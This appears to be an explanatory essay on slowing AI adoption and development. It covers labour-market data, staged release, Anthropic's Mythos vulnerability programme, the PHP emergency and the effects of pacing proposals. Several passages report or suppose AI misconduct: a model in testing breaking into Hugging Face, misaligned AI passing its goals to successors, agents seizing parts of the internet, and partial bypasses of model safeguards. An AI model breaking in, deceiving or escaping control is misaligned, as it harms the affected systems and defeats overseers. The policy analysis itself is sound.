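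*The AI Layoff Trap (2026)* gives a different reason to restrain automation. Dismissed workers spend less, so firms lose customers, but each firm bears only a small part of the loss it causes. If automating a task costs an industry *ℓ* in lost sales and there are *N* firms, a firm counts only *ℓ*/*N*. The right tax is therefore:

*τ* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)

With 20 firms, the tax covers 95% of the loss. A longer timetable alone wouldn't remove the incentive to automate, since each firm would still ignore most of the harm it caused. But the extra time could help if workers used it to find new jobs and so kept their spending up.

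### Waiting to learn whether a technology is dangerous

A society might also delay adoption because it doesn't yet know what the technology will do. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but may turn out to cause great harm through misuse rather than unemployment. If it does, some sectors that adopted it won't be able to switch back.

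A sector should adopt the technology once the gain from using it now exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck with it. Rearranging a formula in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) gives:

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [(*δ* − *α*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ) + *Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ)]

The left side is the extra output from the new technology. *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the productivity of the new and old technologies, and *α* scales the output of the new one. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is how often disaster strikes if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracketed term is the long-run loss from being stuck, which depends on the damage *δ*, the discount rate *ρ* and the growth rates *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ.

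For example, if a power company would save $10 million a year with AI but lose $2 billion if it got stuck with a dangerous system, it should wait until the yearly chance of that is below 0.5%. A firm that uses AI to write advertisements has far less to lose and can start much earlier. As time passes without a disaster, *μ* falls and more sectors adopt AI. The best path of adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up.

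Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth makes being stuck with the technology much worse. With a discount rate of 5%, raising the growth rate from 2% to 3% multiplies the first term in the bracket by 1.5, while today's gain stays the same.

Society loses extra output while it waits, and sometimes waiting isn't worth that loss. If every sector could switch back immediately (*η* = 0), the right side would be zero and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. Waiting is also pointless if the damage would be small enough.

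In the formula, society becomes better informed as time passes, however few sectors adopt the technology, and nothing is added for what people learn by using it. OpenAI's case for releasing AI in steps rests instead on people learning through use. If that is right, a cautious society that kept AI out of most workplaces would stay ignorant of its dangers for longer. A sensible compromise would be to use AI first in sectors that can easily switch back, and learn from the experience there.

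In all these models, the government controls how quickly firms adopt a technology, not how quickly laboratories improve it. The models therefore support limits on workplace adoption much better than they support slowing the race between AI companies.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

The clearest signs of AI's effect on employment are among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. This gap had widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

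The 19% is a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job. If employment in the exposed group fell from 100 to 89 while employment in the other group rose from 100 to 110, the gap would be 19%. Some of the gap could therefore come from growth in jobs that AI can't do.

Critics have other explanations. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reported, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues had tried to account for other economic shocks. The absence of a gap among experienced workers doesn't settle the question, because firms cutting costs for any reason often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Still, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

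The Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris compared hiring in France across more than 1,500 occupations between November 2022 and March 2026. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, a gap of 20.8 percentage points. Among people over 50, the gap was 3.8 points. Permanent hiring of young software developers and engineers fell by 42%.

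Young people in the most exposed occupations received 75,000 fewer permanent contracts in a year, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*. Employers don't seem to have offered temporary contracts instead, since hiring across all contract types fell by 22.1% in the exposed occupations and rose by 1% in the others.

Firms in France aren't dismissing more people. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that about 600 of the roughly 6,000 firms in the study said they used AI intensively, and that their total employment had not fallen significantly compared with other firms. This looks like the slow path in the clerks' example, where existing workers keep their jobs but fewer newcomers are hired.

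But the number of young people whose permanent contracts ended also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. People stay in a job when they see few others. If departures among the claims clerks also fell by 23%, from 4% to about 3.1% a year, the insurers could no longer absorb a 30% cut in ten years without dismissals and would need more than 11. Part of the French drop may reflect the shortage of recent recruits, who tend to leave more often, but an employer that relies on natural departures should expect fewer of them as jobs become scarce.

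The French researchers don't claim that AI caused the change. Interest rates rose in the same period, and technology firms were shrinking after the pandemic. Remote work may matter too. Firms that used remote work more had written down more of their procedures, which made the tasks easier to automate. These firms later adopted AI faster.

The pattern is different in Canada. Statistics Canada compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months before August 2026. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI is more likely to replace people. In jobs with little exposure to AI, it fell further, from 4% to 3.3%. Hiring and departures mostly stayed within their historical range.

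These numbers don't rule out an effect of AI. American tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth all affected Canada's labour market, and if they hit low-exposure jobs hardest, they could hide a smaller effect of AI on more exposed jobs. The results also depend on the starting date. In coding-heavy jobs the hiring rate fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so much of the decline came before ChatGPT existed.

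The Bank of Canada's findings are more worrying. Since 2019, the risk of unemployment has risen for workers in highly exposed occupations, mainly because unemployed people find it harder to get hired there. Workers in these occupations have not been losing or leaving jobs much more often than others. Both Canadian analyses find that the difficulty is in getting a job rather than keeping one. Their results conflict less than they appear to, since the central bank started its comparison three years earlier and focused on people looking for work.

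None of this evidence isolates the effect of pace. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, researchers usually score each occupation by how much of its work AI could do or how much people use AI for it, then compare employment trends. A high score indicates more potential change, but doesn't show how fast that change is happening. The French survey did ask firms how intensively they used AI, but only in early 2026, so it doesn't show whether a firm reached that level quickly or gradually. Researchers have also had little time to study the question. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that researchers can't yet determine even AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms still use it only modestly.

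## Staged release and the time defenders need

Workers may need decades to leave a declining occupation, but security teams may have only months to prepare for a new AI capability, because attackers will use it as soon as they can get it. An AI company can delay attackers' access with a staged release, giving a new system to a limited group first and widening access later. The benefit of the delay depends on what defenders get done before it ends.

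### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes the gap between the strongest models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". While it lasts, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For a capability like finding flaws in software, the steps are roughly these:

1. A developer discovers that its newest model has the capability.
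2. It gives defenders access to the model, or at least warns them.
3. Defenders find flaws, and the people who maintain the software write fixes, called patches.
4. Hospitals, banks and households install the patches.
5. Rivals catch up, and somebody releases an open model with the same capability, which anyone can download and run without safeguards.

The buffer lasts from the first step to the fifth, so every week defenders spend waiting for access or writing patches leaves one less week to install the patches.

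The fifth step is hard to prevent for long because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3.

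Toner therefore thinks that governments can't keep a dangerous capability from terrorists indefinitely. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls were enormously expensive, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out, even though they were easier to enforce because enriched uranium stayed scarce.

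She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide availability, or researchers can forecast a capability earlier so that defenders start sooner. Forecasting has the advantage of not restricting anyone's access. For example, the American research agency DARPA funded work on securing infrastructure before AI systems were good at finding flaws.

Toner doesn't promise that this will work. Several threats could arrive within a few years, or a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also limits the argument to people misusing AI. A buffer is little help against a system that escapes its developer's control before anyone outside has access to it.

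### Why installing patches matters more than writing them

Suppose a capability becomes widely available after *B* months, patches take *F* months to write, and owners update half of the remaining systems every *H* months. The share of systems still exposed when the buffer ends is:

exposed = 0.5^((*B* − *F*)/*H*)

If wide availability follows in six months, patches take one month and owners update half of the remaining systems every six months, the result is 0.5^(5/6), or about 56%. The table changes one number at a time:

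| Change | Still exposed when the buffer ends |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Patches are ready immediately | 50% |
| Owners update half of the remaining systems every three months | 31% |
| Wide availability takes 12 months | 28% |
| Owners update half of the remaining systems every month | 3% |

Eliminating the month spent writing patches protects only another 6% of systems. Installing patches twice as fast protects another 25%, almost as much as doubling the buffer. Faster installation also helps with every later flaw, whereas a developer has to decide on a new delay for each model.

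The formula assumes that owners will eventually update every system. If they have abandoned 30% of systems, the share still exposed after six months is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.56, or 69%. No delay can bring that share below 30%. The abandoned systems need some other protection, such as disconnecting them from the internet.

Publishing a patch can also make systems less safe if their owners are slow to install it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. In one of Anthropic's tests, its Mythos model took 31 minutes to produce a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Defenders used to have more time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it.

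### How long the buffer lasts

A six-month buffer is realistic for AI systems that are good at hacking. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. This forecast concerns rival developers and comes from a company that wants defenders to hurry. Open models may take longer. Toner puts their usual lag at months or years, and writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing centre can often run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later.

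Prices can fall faster than that. On 9 June, Anthropic began selling models comparable to or somewhat stronger than its restricted April model for less than half the price. The cost of running the models may not have fallen as much, because an early, restricted product may be priced unusually high.

A leak can also cut short the time that staged release gives defenders. In 2023, Meta gave researchers access to its language model Llama on request, and someone leaked the model online a week later.

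### Avoid, defend, remedy

Defenders can do much more with the time than patch software. Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain that leads from AI to harm. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. A staged release acts on the second link, the spread of the capability. Adaptation acts on the last three. Society can avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the damage afterwards. These are some of their examples:

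| Risk | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake media that mislead voters | Make election interference a crime | Teach people to check what they see, and label authentic recordings | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the election |
| Cyberattacks on vital services | Agree between countries to prosecute attackers | Use AI to find and patch flaws | Give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid |
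| AI systems making high-stakes decisions without effective oversight | Restrict automation in some government roles | Require a person to approve decisions | Remove harmful systems from their roles |

The paper offers these as illustrations and doesn't say which would work best. But remedies have one clear advantage over patches, because a hospital generator works whatever caused the power cut, while a patch protects against one flaw, and only after somebody has found it. In the worked example, the exposed 56% would depend on remedies.

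Bernardi and colleagues recommend a repeating cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. They support staged release because it gives people more time to go through this cycle, though the delay achieves very little if nobody starts the cycle.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first well-known staged release of a language model. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It staged the release by size, publishing smaller versions for everyone before the full model. *Staged release*, an online post about the practice, quotes OpenAI's timetable:

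- In February 2019 it released a version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training.
- In May it released a version with 355 million, along with sample texts from all four versions. Researchers could use the samples to measure bias and to train people and software to recognise machine-written text.
- In August it released a version with 774 million and a first report.
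- In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion, and an updated report.

In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its detection software recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people found the full model's texts only slightly more credible than those of the previous version, rating them 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72.

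The absence of misuse doesn't show that the delay worked, since the fears may have been exaggerated. OpenAI also controlled only part of the timetable, because two graduate students at Brown University published their own model of the same size in August. Defenders therefore had about six months to prepare, whatever OpenAI did.

Research from the delay didn't stay useful for long either. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew a newer detector, built for ChatGPT-era text, because it was too inaccurate. The fifth premise of gradual exposure failed here in a small way, since a defence that worked against a weak model did not carry over to stronger ones.

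Companies now mostly keep their models on their own computers, and "staged release" has become a looser term. It can mean releasing a weaker version first, admitting only a few users, or switching off some features. According to the post, these measures are fairly unimportant while each model is only slightly better than the last, but matter more once a small improvement could enable a catastrophe.

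### Who had Mythos, and what they fixed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from public release because of its hacking ability. It gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services, access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care.

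According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code is public and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched it for flaws and reported them to the maintainers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's early totals, and Anthropic (2026) gives later ones:

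| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to deal with the 4,458 that remained, even if no more arrived. In May, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but for most flaws the main delay is the wait before anyone starts work on them. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

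These numbers somewhat overstate the backlog. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are probably mistaken, and maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, rated six as minor and had nine still to assess. The rejected reports still took time to review.

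VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every patch it knows of. VulnCheck also found that attackers were known to have used only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the programme.

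Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic withholds details because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a partial answer, its ledger lists a coded fingerprint of each finding. People can use the fingerprint later to check that the company hasn't altered its records, but it doesn't show whether a flaw is serious.

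Companies that own their code patch it faster than open-source maintainers do. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a weaker, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws. The main obstacle for open-source software is therefore a shortage of people to check reports and write patches, and a longer delay would help only if somebody paid for more people. Anthropic's count of patches covers only those that maintainers have published, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed them.

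The restricted period ended on 9 June, only nine weeks after the announcement, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Most requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry go to a weaker model instead. Vetted defenders got Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards removed. The US government then used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models, and the company later restored it.

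### The PHP emergency

In August 2026, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, found two flaws in PHP that could let attackers take over a web server. About 70% of websites whose programming language is known use PHP. PHP's maintainers planned to publish patches on 21 October, but someone leaked information about the flaws a day earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October.

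Writing the patches took the whole buffer, about two months, so website owners had no protected time to install them. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that some distributors of PHP received the patches in advance, so their customers could at least update quickly. Within hours of the announcement, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing millions of attempted attacks.

Three weeks later there were still only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia had gone offline while they installed the patches, and Australia's cybersecurity agency had taken down the website that carried its advice on the emergency. Cloudflare had started blocking known attacks on its customers. Taking services offline and blocking attacks both count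 as defence in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, and neither requires a patch.

Defenders were also lucky that the flaws turned out to be much harder to exploit on a real website than in a demonstration. If they had been easier to exploit, the same response could have gone badly. Some break-ins may never have become known.

The emergency also showed how few resources some vital software projects have for security. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that the foundation behind PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Its team had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not recognized the danger. When the news broke, 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received regular support. The team made emergency patches for some of those versions, but many website owners will never install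 them, and a staged release of an AI model would not have protected those neglected sites.

### Attacks on old weaknesses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, making some services unavailable and breaching some systems. *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, in Folha de Pernambuco, says the attackers used cheap open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. Defenders therefore no longer have extra time to prepare for simple attacks, and resellers can weaken a company's limits on who uses its models.

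UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that, according to the NCSC, the attackers exploited weaknesses that organisations had let build up over years, such as easily guessed passwords. AI made these attacks faster and cheaper. Thousands of Mythos patches would not have stopped them, because the attackers weren't using newly discovered flaws or known flaws that owners had failed to patch.

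Defenders didn't keep up here, although they had years to correct these weaknesses. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, blames organisations for spending too little. He says they have "got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The British government has promised £60 million for the first phase of a national defence system and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across the economy.

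The size of the problem is less clear than its cause. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. That count ends just before the rise began. Some of the later increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI after that summer's news.

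The PHP emergency and the NCSC's findings suggest that defenders respond well to a problem only when it has a deadline. An organisation that will shut its website overnight because of a public warning may still leave a weak password in place for ten years. A staged release may therefore help most when the developer announces the date wider access will begin.

### Should companies delay public release?

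Some people who worry about existential risk think holding models back does more harm than good. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes post from around late June 2026, argues that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it.

A restricted release leaves most defenders without the best tools. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, warned in April that security staff everywhere would face a flood of patches, while Glasswing's large partners had a head start (IT Brew, *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare*, 2026). Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need access.

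Delaying a release also hides a model's capabilities from the public. When a company then releases a strong model, the jump is larger, and people have had less of the experience with weaker systems that gradual exposure requires.

Finally, the post argues that the worst dangers begin inside the company. If an AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend, and it does the research that produces its successor, the successor may share those goals. Safety tests before public release will then come too late. The break-in at Hugging Face by a model still in testing gives this argument some support.

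The objection to public release is that attackers would get the model on the same day as defenders. In May, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The post acknowledges that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but says the risk of catastrophe from Mythos is quite low. It also acknowledges that public release helps rivals build stronger AI sooner, which may be the biggest drawback of release.

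How many defenders need early access to a model depends on where the weakness is. If a flaw is in Firefox, Mozilla can fix it for every user, so giving Mozilla the model early achieves most of the benefit. If the weakness is in how each of 100,000 companies has set up its own network, every company's security team has to find its own, and an early-access programme with 200 members will hardly help them. The NCSC's findings suggest that weaknesses in how companies set up their networks cause much of the present trouble, but many of those are simple enough for ordinary public models to find.

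The public can also learn about a capability without using it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's capabilities on the day it restricted access, and the news quickly reached security staff and governments. But some sceptics said the claim that the model was too dangerous to release was a marketing strategy, and people without access had no good way to check.

Fable 5 is a compromise that lets everyone see how capable the model is at most tasks while its safeguards block the most dangerous uses. Anthropic says the safeguards activate in under 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way around them, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Safeguards like these give defenders more time, but not indefinitely. They also redirect a small hospital's security team to the weaker model unless the team qualifies for special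 access.

Defenders need more time in biology than in cybersecurity because nobody can protect a population against a new virus in two weeks. They can use that time to stockpile protective equipment, develop broader vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Defenders also lose less when a model refuses dangerous biology requests than when it refuses dangerous cybersecurity requests. The argument for restricting access is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking, even though most of the experience of 2026 comes from hacking.

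The post's main recommendation is that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and their own use of the new models. Otherwise, the private models keep improving while everybody else prepares for the old ones.

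## How much time a slowdown gains

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, whereas a staged release doesn't slow development itself. Most Americans want slower development, and in 2026 many people inside the industry began asking for it too. On 4 June Anthropic urged the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Later that summer over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

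A slowdown barely delays stronger systems if a rival carries on or if the company that paused catches up afterwards. Even a real delay helps only if people use it to do the work it was meant for.

### Amodei's case for slowing down now

The most influential call for pacing was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay that Altman and Musk quickly backed. Amodei called for pacing because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly through AI systems helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similarly bad aims could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

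Campaigners called for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thinks it made little sense then because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world, deceive people to any great extent or carry out serious cyberattacks. Studying them to understand the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". Today's models do show such behaviour, so researchers can learn from it. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

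He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some agreements of this kind are legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
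3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei's argument about 2023 is good when applied to alignment research but weak when applied to other preparations. Even without a dangerous model to study, legislators could have used the time to write rules, and software maintainers could have used it to fix old flaws. Society's preparations often take longer than a laboratory's, so they need to start earlier.

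### Six weeks or three days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

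The AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its forecasting model and estimated that dangerous capabilities will arrive a median of two to three days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That is about 6% of the delay, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because it assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. While pretraining waits, researchers can still test new methods, and existing models can still write code and run experiments. When pretraining does start, it benefits from whatever they found. A simple formula shows how these things shrink a delay:

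real delay = *D* × *s* × (1 − *r*)

Here *D* is the announced delay, *s* is the share of progress that stops, and *r* is the share of the lost progress that the company later recovers. If a fifth of progress stops for 42 days and the company later recovers 70% of the loss, the real delay is about 2.5 days. These inputs are illustrative, and other combinations would give the same result.

Anthropic mainly wanted better protection for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so two or three days is the wrong measure of what the slowdown gains it. Thieves can't steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist yet, so the security team has six more weeks before it needs to guard this one, even though legislators and schools gain almost nothing.

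Amodei also proposed a waiting period. By law, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimated the effects, as did Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
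| 14-day wait for each new model | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | AI does all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | AI can do nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |

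A 14-day wait for every generation of AI models gains more time than a single six-week delay because the waits add up. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that superintelligence is six generations away once AI starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

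Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even so, 126 days is well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström, who wants a halt rather than a slowdown, decided he should have written 85.

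### What companies did with the time

Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Many of the first group came from teams that make models more capable, so moving them may slow Anthropic down in a way the pretraining date doesn't show. The company has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

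Outsiders can't confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic also launched new models on 22 September and 9 November, between the two essays. Tech Trenches still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

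Spending more time on safety doesn't always show whether a model is safe. In the autumn OpenAI found that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says the testers still couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A few more weeks would have helped only if the testers had known of a better test.

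### If rivals carry on

When one company pauses alone, its closest rival soon becomes the leader. If the leader stops for *D* months and the next company is *G* months behind, the strongest AI in the world arrives later by at most:

min(*D*, *G*)

If a company pauses for six months while a rival is one month behind, the world gains at most a month. The company also loses its lead, so no company wants to pause first. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework says the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

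The same worry applies to countries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's proposal, but President Trump rejected it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

But China's speed depends partly on American progress, so an American slowdown would give Chinese companies less to copy. They train their models on the outputs of American ones, copy methods that others have already proved and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the public frontier and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. China is behind partly because the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing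 power as their Chinese competitors.

The AI Futures Project estimates America's lead over China at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to close it if the United States stopped completely. This implies that China would move at between a third and two-thirds of America's present speed. If America slowed to half speed, China would never catch up at the lower end of that range and would need about four years at the upper end. This is too optimistic, since China could still copy some models from a slower America, and stolen weights could erase the lead immediately. Still, it suggests that competition with China allows a moderate slowdown but not a halt of several years by America alone.

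Amodei and the AI Futures Project draw opposite conclusions from this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown.

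### Catching up afterwards

A pause can also lose much of its effect once it ends, because companies may keep buying chips and researchers may keep finding better algorithms during the pause. If every company stopped for a year and then moved at one and a half times the old speed because of these gains, a system that was two years away when the pause began would take 12 + 24/1.5 = 28 months. The pause would have delayed it by four months instead of twelve.

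The pause would also make change more abrupt. Society would have a quiet year, then face two years' worth of progress in 16 months. That could be worse than no pause for a policy that depends on small steps. The AI Futures Project worries about this most with long international agreements, which could leave a lot of computing power unused. A slower but steady pace avoids some of the problem because companies keep using their chips and people keep encountering new systems.

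The AI Futures Project thinks that time gained late in AI development is the most valuable, because the risks are higher then and stronger AI can help with safety research. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* mentions a related argument, that companies should get as close as possible to dangerous AI, then stop and do the safety work. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this kind of plan to braking just before a cliff. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

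The best time for a slowdown also depends on who needs the extra time. An alignment researcher may learn most from the last model before the dangerous one. A country that has to train inspectors or replace hospital software needs years, and can start before that model exists.

### Who should set the pace

Many people who want slower development don't want AI companies to control it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He is especially critical of placing evaluators inside the companies. Bank supervisors have power because the law places them in banks, whereas AI companies can withdraw an evaluator's access. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will also be tempted to join the company. Karpf compares the arrangement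 to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, which failed to expose the company's fraud.

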